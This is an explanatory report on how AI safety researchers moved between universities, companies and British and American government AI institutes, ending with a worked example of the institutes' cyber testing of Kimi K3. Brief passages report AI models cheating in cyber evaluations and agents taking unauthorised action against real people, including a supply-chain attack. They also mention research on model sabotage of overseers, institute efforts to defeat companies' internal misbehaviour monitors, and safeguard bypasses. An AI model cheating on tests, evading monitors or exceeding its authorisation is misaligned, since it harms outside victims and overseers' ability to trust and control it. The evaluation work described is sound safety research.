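# How AI safety researchers moved between universities, companies and government AI security institutes

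## Where do AI safety researchers work, and what counts as a move?

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of their work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. For most of the field's short history, these researchers worked at universities, AI companies or non-profits. In 2023 Britain and the United States each founded a public institute to study advanced AI, and other governments followed. The new institutes needed people who already understood the models, most of whom had jobs elsewhere.

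Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A government AI institute is a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI and researches its risks, usually without regulatory power. Institutes without that power depend on voluntary access, which means a developer agrees to open a model to them and can later withdraw access because no law requires it.

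The British institute, UK AISI, was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, which this report calls the US centre, is part of the Commerce Department and has been renamed twice.

### Four employers

Universities pay their professors' salaries, but professors usually have to raise the money for students and computers themselves, from public research funders, foundations and sometimes companies. Their computers are modest by industry standards. They can work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and can query commercial models for a fee. They usually can't find out how a company trained its best model or what its unreleased models can do. Other academics judge their work through peer review, citations and promotion committees. Nobody can order a tenured professor to change topic, but funders can make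 some topics much easier to pay for than others.

AI companies pay their staff from revenue and investors' money, often partly in shares. Their safety staff have access to the newest models, including the parameters and the training process, and can run experiments on far larger computing clusters. This access and the pay drew many academics to the companies. Colleagues judge the work by a more practical standard, which is whether a method improves the next model or settles a question about its release. The company decides what its staff may publish.

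Non-profits get most of their money from philanthropy. METR and Apollo Research evaluate models, Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that might be untrustworthy, and MATS trains newcomers. Their researchers use the public versions of models, plus whatever a developer agrees to share. Donors ask whether anybody used the results, so a non-profit may have trouble raising next year's money if neither companies nor officials use its findings.

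Taxpayers fund government institutes. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before their release. It judges work by how useful it is to officials. On its careers page, it asks for people who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't", which is very different from what a tenure committee looks for, but it also offers opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure".

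The American job is rather different. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses the American centre, describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre runs unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The US Department of Commerce described much the same tasks in 2025, when the wording was still "AI" rather than "SI". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A researcher who cares about publishing would therefore have good reason to treat the British and American bodies as different kinds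 of employer.

### Kinds of move

People in the field use "moving" for several arrangements, which differ in who pays the researcher, who can tell them what to work on, and whether they can return to their old job.

Resignation is the simplest kind of move. The researcher leaves one post for another, and the old employer has no further claim on them. Published biographies seldom give the terms of a move, so readers often have to infer them. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming UK AISI's chief technology officer. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Because some recruits, like Beaumont, already worked for the state, counting the institute's recruits would overstate how many people government gained.

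A researcher on a leave of absence works full time for the new employer while the old one, typically a university, holds their post open for a fixed period. To the new employer this looks like any other hire, but the university's website may not show the move, since the researcher's name and photograph often stay up. Some researchers return and others resign when the period ends, so any recent count of departures is provisional.

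A researcher with a joint appointment splits the week between a university post and a company or government post. The researcher's students keep their supervisor, and the second employer gets an expert it might not have been able to hire full-time. Answering to both employers can be awkward, because a university expects its staff to publish and the other employer may want to approve papers first.

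A secondment is a temporary transfer to another employer with a right to return. On its careers page, UK AISI mentions secondments and consulting contracts alongside ordinary full-time employment, and warns that the benefits may differ. Secondments are a cheap way to borrow skills, but they are a problem when the original employer is an AI company, because the secondee may return to a firm whose models the institute tests.

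An adviser gives up much less. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known machine learning researchers, sits on UK AISI's advisory board, as do people from national security. An adviser can influence what an institute studies without running experiments there.

Grants change a researcher's work but not their employer. UK AISI says it can put more than £15 million into grants for outside research. A professor who takes one keeps the same post and salary, but may spend three years on a problem that the institute chose. This doesn't count as a move if the question is who employs researchers, though a large grant may matter more than a part-time post in influencing what the field works on.

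### Why the headcounts disagree

If a professor spends two days a week at a government institute and has three doctoral students funded by one of its grants, a payroll count gives the government two-fifths of a researcher. A count of names on staff pages includes the professor twice, once at the university and once at the institute. A count of everyone whose work the institute pays for gives four people. Each method is defensible, but comparing figures from different methods can mislead.

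The usual reference for the size of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. McAleese estimated that there were about 600 in technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then made an educated guess at the size of each from its website, LinkedIn page and published output.

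McAleese sorted the organisations by research topic. Sorting the active ones by employer instead, and counting once an organisation that he had entered twice, gives roughly this for technical staff:

| Employer | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | 270 | Apart Research 40, METR 31, MATS 20 |
| Companies | 160 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, Goodfire 29 |
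| Universities | 130 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15, David Bau's group 12 |
| Government bodies | 50 | UK AISI 50, ARIA (a British research funding agency) 1 |

A few small organisations could fit in either of two rows. McAleese listed 50 people doing non-technical work at the European AI Office, 25 at UK AISI and 10 at the US centre. Including those doing technical work, public bodies employed at least 135 of about 1,100 people, or about one in eight.

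McAleese's total is probably the right order of magnitude, but his counts for individual organisations are less reliable. He accepted a reader's point that he had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out anyone who does safety work under another label or for part of the week. Chinese groups are nearly absent. He counted ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one of its staff put the figure nearer 18. He listed 50 technical staff at UK AISI, while the institute reports more than 100, though later hiring may account for some of the gap. Other counts appear too high. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the count.

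His estimate that technical staff grew 21% a year deserves even less weight. He calculated it as if every organisation had been its 2025 size since its founding, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the early numbers and makes later growth look slower than it was.

A newer estimate for companies is much higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that four AI companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Only months before, McAleese had counted 15 technical and ten governance staff at OpenAI. This eightfold difference probably comes from the definitions used rather than from hiring. McAleese tried to count teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of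 what goes on inside a model), whereas Olson counted safety-oriented roles more broadly. Even her broader count supports her complaint that safety staff are a small share of the workforce. Using her figure in the table would make companies, rather than non-profits, the field's largest employers.

Counting papers avoids the need to rely on job titles. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the research output of five companies with that of six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about one in eight of the 9,439 generative AI papers they collected from between January 2020 and March 2025. This method includes professors who publish on safety but wouldn't call themselves safety researchers. It misses research that companies don't publish, and the comparison leaves out government institutes, some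 of whose work goes to ministers and never becomes a paper.

The size of the field also depends on whether trainees count as researchers. AI safety fellowship programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, around twice McAleese's total for the whole field in 2025. Most of these fellows are junior, and it is unclear how many will find jobs.

All of these figures count people in place at a given time, so they are a poor guide to movement. McAleese lists two university groups as closing in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with ten people, and Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, with five. Their staff drop out of the university total, but the table doesn't show whether they went to companies, to government, to another university or out of the field. Finding that out requires tracing them by name.

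### Timeline of the two institutes

- **2023:** The British government sets up the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **November 2023:** The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, which the government launches at the Bletchley Park summit.
- **November 2023:** The US government announces its own AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department.
- **14 February 2025:** The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute, a change that put security and criminal misuse to the fore.
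- **3 June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a date that comes from Carvao (2025), writing the next day.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump signs an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in favour of "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces.
- **By 12 October 2026:** The US centre has become CAISSI, the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

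## Why did AI safety gain university posts and then lose researchers to companies?

AI safety entered universities through a philosophy department. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to study what might decide humanity's long-term prospects, and at first it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book in 2009 on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Meanwhile, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

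Ordinary research funders preferred topics with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and by Sandberg's account FHI started with none of these. James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology, funded it instead. The Oxford school he endowed gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, when the institute had a director and about three salaried researchers, and another £1.2 million by 2014. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

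Cambridge followed Oxford in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gave the centre early funding. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the centre's first executive director. In 2016 the Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Neither centre was mainly for people who train neural networks.

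Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. His students could write an ordinary computer science thesis on how a machine might learn what people want, and then apply for faculty jobs in the usual way. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the first, became a professor at MIT. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had divided about $7 million among 37 research teams, most of it from Elon Musk. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute received $1.8 million of that.

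By the early 2020s several professors known for mainstream machine learning research were turning to safety, among them Samuel Bowman at New York University and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at Toronto. Their universities had hired them to work on language processing or the training of neural networks, and tenure let them change research topics, so nobody had to create new posts for them. Their jobs were therefore much more secure than those at FHI, which depended on gifts and on the goodwill of a philosophy faculty.

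That goodwill ran out, and in 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). A large part of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. FHI's biggest team, the Governance of AI Program, left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. In late 2023 the faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames bureaucracy, and reports that staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get access to a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. He is partisan, and the faculty might well give a different account. But FHI couldn't spend the money it had, so it was hardly losing people because companies outbid it. In its closing statement, FHI noted that AI companies, government agencies, non-profits and specialised academic centres had taken up its topics.

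### How many academics left

Companies outbid universities for computer science researchers, though the large studies cover AI researchers in general and don't count safety researchers separately. In the best-known early summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Later work has refined and complicated these findings.

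*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked researchers through the affiliations on their papers. Of the 60,701 AI researchers whose careers could be observed for at least five years, 4,751, or 8%, had started in academia and later become mainly affiliated with a company. Elite universities lost the most. When researchers at the five top-ranked institutions changed employer, a quarter went to industry. Smaller but not trivial numbers moved from industry to academia. The 8% figure is probably too low, because the method misses anyone who joins a company and stops publishing.

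*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American payroll records, which cover people whether or not they publish. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics who left each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021, and from 4.4% to 6.6% among those under 40. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

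An annual exit rate of 3.4% is lower than talk of an exodus suggests. At that rate, a department of 30 researchers would lose about one a year. The count includes some doctoral students and postdocs as well as professors. The losses do damage because they continue year after year and because the rate is about twice as high for young researchers.

Neither study can show moves into government. Jurowetzki and colleagues grouped government agencies with universities, while Akcigit and colleagues counted everyone outside universities as industry. Both datasets also end before the first government AI institute opened.

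Many researchers never take an academic job. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched about 150,000 computer science authors to their online career profiles. Among those with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. The share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%, so other employers account for more than half of academia's loss.

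The newest figures point the other way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on the Taulbee Survey, an annual census of computer science departments in the United States and Canada, for the first jobs of new AI PhDs:

| Year of PhD | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 |

Industry hired about as many new graduates in 2024 as in 2022, while academia hired nearly twice as many. Among graduates who went into industry, academia or government, industry's share fell from 77% to 65% and academia's rose from 22% to 33%. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. The figures do count against the claim that universities can no longer attract young researchers, but they cover only first jobs, so they don't measure how many professors leave in mid-career.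 They also count postdocs, which last only a few years, as academic jobs. Universities could be hiring more new graduates while losing more of their established staff.

Government's share (last column) nearly tripled from its 2021 low, but in 2024 it was still only nine people, about 2% of that year's graduates. Any government institute that wants many people with AI doctorates therefore has to recruit most of them from other employers.

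### Computing power, access and pay

People usually attribute the departures to computing power, access to the internals of the newest models, or pay. The effects of these are hard to separate because the same few companies offer all three.

One explanation is that researchers moved to companies for computing power. Industry now produces more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI, and the computing power behind AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than any university's budget. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing her own faculty to AI companies. In The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), she names computing power, data and the prospect of lucrative stock market listings as attractions.

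If researchers leave universities for computing power, those in deep learning, the subfield that needs the most of it, should leave soonest. Jurowetzki and colleagues tested something close to this with a survival model, which estimates how much each characteristic of a researcher raises or lowers the chance of moving in a given year. With only basic controls such as seniority and gender, working on deep learning raised the chance of a move to industry by about 76%. Once they added citations, number of papers and co-author networks, the figure fell to about 19%. Most of the apparent effect of deep learning therefore arose because the people working on it were more cited and better connected, and companies wanted such researchers.

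Akcigit and colleagues offer better support. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that, the yearly rate at which young academics left for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed flat. If academics had just tired of universities, smaller and newer firms should have gained too. Large firms had the data and computers to exploit transformers, but they also had the money to hire star researchers, and this evidence can't show which mattered more.

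Access to model internals can't explain the early departures, because for most of the 2010s the big companies published their methods freely and a professor could rebuild much of what Google had done. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training method, and by 2025 companies were increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts for their most capable systems. The payroll data stop in 2021, so they don't show whether secrecy has sped up departures since. Secrecy is a plausible reason for safety researchers to join companies, and perhaps a stronger one than for other AI researchers, because testing whether the newest model deceives its developers requires access to that model, while a better training method can be demonstrated on a small one. Open-weight models are a partial substitute for that access.

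Pay is the easiest cause to measure. In 2001 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year and the top 1% in academia earned $301,000. By 2021 they earned $1.94 million and $392,000. These figures are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised stock options. Akcigit and colleagues also found that AI academics who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than those who moved to another university. Among scientists of all kinds, the gap was 23%.

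Yet the pay gap at the top grew fivefold over the two decades, while the yearly exit rate rose by only about half after 2010. Most academics evidently turned the money down or never got an offer. Miserocchi and colleagues studied first-time submitters to ICLR, a leading AI conference that also publishes its rejections. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones whose papers had similar ratings. Acceptance made male students more likely to join a top firm but no more likely to get a tenure-track job, while the reverse was true for female students. Unless the firms were less keen to hire the women, people with similar credentials made different choices when faced with the same pay gap.

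The ICLR comparison also points to a cause missing from the usual list, that companies seek out researchers. Across all first-time authors, having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Professors teach their students to publish at the best conferences because that is how academic careers begin, and recruiters at large companies use the same papers to decide whom to contact.

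### Five careers between chair and company

Allan Dafoe left a political science post at Yale and joined FHI in 2017 to set up its governance programme, where his colleagues included Jade Leung, who later joined UK AISI. In 2021, the year the programme left Oxford, he went to DeepMind, where he came to direct work on frontier safety and governance. Dafoe studies policy and strategy, so he had little need for a computing cluster. He more likely wanted to be close to the people who decide how to build and release models, a motive that none of the three usual causes quite includes.

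Anca Dragan fits the standard explanation far better. A Berkeley professor and a senior researcher at CHAI, she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in early 2024 while keeping her Berkeley title. She moved because frontier safety research requires data, computing power and a budget, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI companies are emptying universities. The article also cites a rough count by *The Atlantic* of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

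Samuel Bowman took leave from New York University in 2022 to join Anthropic, and he stayed at the company to lead safety research. Although he had only taken leave, his alignment group at the university closed in 2024.

Roger Grosse has worked at Anthropic while remaining a professor at Toronto. In 2023 he and colleagues, including Toronto doctoral students, published a method for estimating which training documents had most influenced a model's answer. They ran it on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, which no Toronto lab could have done with its own machines. Such arrangements are becoming more common. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers holding a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. They regard these figures as undercounts, because payroll records miss consulting fees.

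Grosse's Toronto colleague David Duvenaud returned to the university after an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, where he led a team that tested models for dangerous tendencies. In 2024 he co-wrote the company's work on whether a model could sabotage its overseers. By January 2025 his papers listed Toronto as his affiliation again. One of the first was *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose control of their institutions little by little, without machines suddenly seizing power. It required time and the freedom to write, but not the access to a company's models that the sabotage tests had needed.

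Returns like Duvenaud's aren't rare, since roughly three in ten of the leavers in the payroll data were no longer in industry within five years. But those people left before 2022, and Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects fewer returns from now on. He predicted that most colleagues now on sabbatical at AI companies would stay there, according to reporting by The Information that the Chinese financial journalist 张 relayed in July 2026 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Gonzalez thought it would be very hard to give up the companies' resources and return to research with graduate students who have hardly any equipment.

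The same article lists some of the year's departures. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Koyejo and Li had been checking companies' models from outside, and had worked together on DecodingTrust, a set of tests published in 2023 for toxic output, privacy leaks and other failures in language models.

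A move to a company can also bring someone into the field. In July 2026, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). No university safety centre had recruited him before he left Toronto for OpenAI.

### New posts in universities

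Universities have kept hiring. In 2025, Maksym Andriushchenko started a group on AI safety and alignment at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, a German academic centre for machine learning, and Zhijing Jin, who also works on the safety of language models, became an assistant professor at Toronto. But junior hires are slow to replace people in Bowman's or Dragan's position, because a new assistant professor needs several years to build a group, and companies may recruit from that group too.

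Philosophy, where AI safety research began, is also hiring again. In October 2026, *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) described surging demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, while other humanities scholars face perhaps the bleakest job market ever. These philosophers are few, and many will work on knowledge, creativity or the nature of minds rather than on preventing serious harm. Still, the appointments mark a change since FHI's early years, when research on AI risk struggled to find a place in even one philosophy department. Universities can also compete for philosophers more easily than for engineers, because philosophers don't need computing clusters, although Tiku notes that AI companies have begun recruiting from philosophy departments too.

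Nobody has a reliable count of new safety posts to compare with the number of departures. The Taulbee figures suggest that the supply of junior academics has recovered, and by McAleese's count universities still have a sizeable share of the field. Universities are most likely gaining junior academics while losing some of the people best placed to supervise them.

### What the departures cost, and what they buy

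The clearest loss is in published research. Three years after moving to companies, researchers in the payroll data published about 64% fewer papers than colleagues who had changed universities, and took out more than six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues found that after five years, people who joined the six big firms were publishing 57% fewer papers overall, and 46% fewer on AI, than people who took tenure-track jobs. From this they calculate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, along with nearly 2,000 in other areas of computer science. They call the figure rough because some researchers may publish more than usual just before a move in the hope of an offer, which would exaggerate the drop afterwards.

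Researchers who move to companies seem to publish fewer papers but, for a while, more influential ones. Those who joined the six firms produced more AI papers in the most-cited tenth, but fewer such papers in other areas of computer science. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who moved with a similar academic who stayed, and found that citations rose after the move, then fell the longer the researcher remained in industry.

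The harm to teaching is harder to measure. Gonzalez describes a cycle in which professors go into industry, learn what they can't learn on campus and bring it back to their students. If they don't come back, the students lose both the professor and the knowledge. Gofman and Jin (2022), cited by Miserocchi and colleagues, found that students founded fewer start-ups after technology firms had hired away their AI professors. This is some evidence of harm to students, but nobody has shown the same effect for safety research. A safety group may have only one or two professors who can supervise a safety thesis, so losing one could well hurt its students more.

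The standard example in the argument about independent criticism is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru in December 2020. Gebru co-led the company's work on AI ethics and was dismissed after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jurowetzki and colleagues open with her case, and they worry that a shrinking pool of public researchers would leave governments less able to understand the technology they regulate. Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar extend this concern in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). Company staff use models months before the public does, so knowledge of what AI can do is concentrating in what the two call the "Silicon Tower". Each professor who leaves a university adds to that concentration, and legislatures lose someone who could have explained the technology without an employer's interest in the answer.

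Researchers who left can reply that freedom to criticise a system is of little use if they can't examine it. Grosse's work on training documents and the sabotage tests by Duvenaud and his colleagues both needed a company's models, and both reached the public. A safety team inside a company can also change a model before its release, whereas an outside critic usually sees it afterwards. This is a strong defence of the research but a weaker answer to the worry about criticism, because the company still decides what its staff may publish, and outsiders can't tell which findings it has kept back. Akcigit and colleagues think universities are well placed to check other people's results independently and to do long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect under commercial pressure. But a professor who wants to check a claim about an unreleased model still needs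 the company's permission to see it.

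## What are government AI security institutes for, and what powers do they have?

Like university researchers, government testers usually need a company's permission to see an unreleased model. But the institutes have seen far more of the newest models than most professors have, because governments have more bargaining power than universities.

Britain set up its institute partly because ChatGPT had surprised ministers. The founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), calls the chatbot's release "a Sputnik moment" and admits surprise at the speed of progress. After the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, gave itself three functions: evaluating advanced models before and after release, carrying out and funding basic safety research, and exchanging information with policymakers, companies,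 academics and other governments.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese bodies and gives a slightly different list. It names three functions, which are research, standards and cooperation, and treats evaluation as an activity that is part of all three. The main difference is standards, which the British list leaves out and which were central to the American body from the start. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) attributes the British list to Araujo, Fort and Guest, so readers will often see the two lists confused.

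The three institutes did quite different work in practice. By late 2024, only the British institute had published substantial test results. The American institute had detailed plans, and Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own. Araujo and colleagues expected Japan to use tests that other institutes had designed.

### Regulators and standards bodies

UK AISI cannot make an AI company hand over data or stop it from releasing a model, whatever the test results are. A medicines regulator, by contrast, can demand trial data from a drug company and keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied. Among government AI safety bodies, the main one with a regulator's powers is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and also has a unit for AI safety.

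A standards body publishes agreed methods so that two laboratories measuring the same thing get comparable answers. It normally works by consensus, with industry taking part, and companies can ignore the result unless a law or a customer requires it. An AI security institute, by contrast, can invent a test and use it the same month. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the centre is part of the national standards agency, and some critics think the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute has also been moving towards standards work. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

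The lack of legal powers was partly deliberate. Araujo and colleagues argue that it kept the institutes small, expert and free of the procedures required of bodies that can fine people, and that it spared them some political fights. They also think that companies cooperated partly because they expected governments to legislate otherwise. According to Kore and Dhawan, some critics suspect that governments use institutes to put off regulation. Three years after the Bletchley summit, the British institute still couldn't compel anybody to hand over a model, which does little to refute that suspicion.

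### How a pre-deployment test works

Before UK AISI existed in its present form, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained promises of early access to their models from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing. It later made more formal arrangements, including a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

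The developer then gives testers access to a version of the model, which may not be the final one. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute reported on alignment tests that had included a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Developers may also switch off the safeguards around a model, because testers learn little about whether it can carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. Some access extends beyond the models to internal systems that subscribers cannot reach. In July 2026, the institute described its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally to detect misbehaviour by their own AI systems.

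The British institute's early tests covered cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, the ability to act autonomously, and jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The institute has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

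Evaluators test models in several ways. They can give a model a large set of tasks and score the answers automatically. Red-teamers, who play the attacker, try to make it misbehave. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a goal, then record what it does over many steps.

A test score can understate what a model can do. UK AISI found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing, so a tester with little computing available may underestimate the danger. Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts as well as the scores, and the institute has built software to help with this.

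The tests themselves can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents that the institute was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident in 2026 and tightened the security of its tests. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or services it relies on. A company might reasonably ask about the incident before lending the institute an unreleased model.

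The developer needs the results before release, while it can still fix problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Araujo and colleagues think a test is most useful when a given result leads to an action chosen in advance. An institute without powers can't require such an action, so the company decides what to do about a bad result.

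Outsiders seldom see the institute's advice to ministers. An exception is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on the growing risks of AI. The institute published the letter on 30 November 2026 at Burnham's request.

UK AISI publishes only some of its work. It has released evaluations of individual models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pooled two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving, but testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. The institute keeps parts of its methods secret so that developers can't prepare a model for the test. It also declines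 to certify any system as safe. This is sensible, because even a small change to an AI product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so an evaluation of one version is a poor guide to the next.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, when the public could use the model but not yet download it, the institutes published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The case therefore shows how the institutes test models, but gives little evidence of how they negotiate with a developer for access to an unreleased one.

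One of the evaluators' two main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks are based on real flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches between triggering a flaw and taking full control. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage in any task, while the strongest models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

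The other test was a cyber range, a simulated company network with built-in flaws. Completing it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with a foothold inside the network and could process only a fixed amount of text.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the best two |
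| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in cyber capability, but could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is weak evidence of its reliability because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 44%. The average step reached is more informative because it uses all ten attempts.

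The institutes also placed the models on a common scale, using a method inspired by item response theory, a statistical technique used in school exams to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about ten times in eleven if it scored 400 points higher. Kimi K3's position on this scale is especially uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks from more areas.

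The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained an attack route its designers had deliberately included. A real company would be harder to attack, though perhaps not by much if it had neglected its security.

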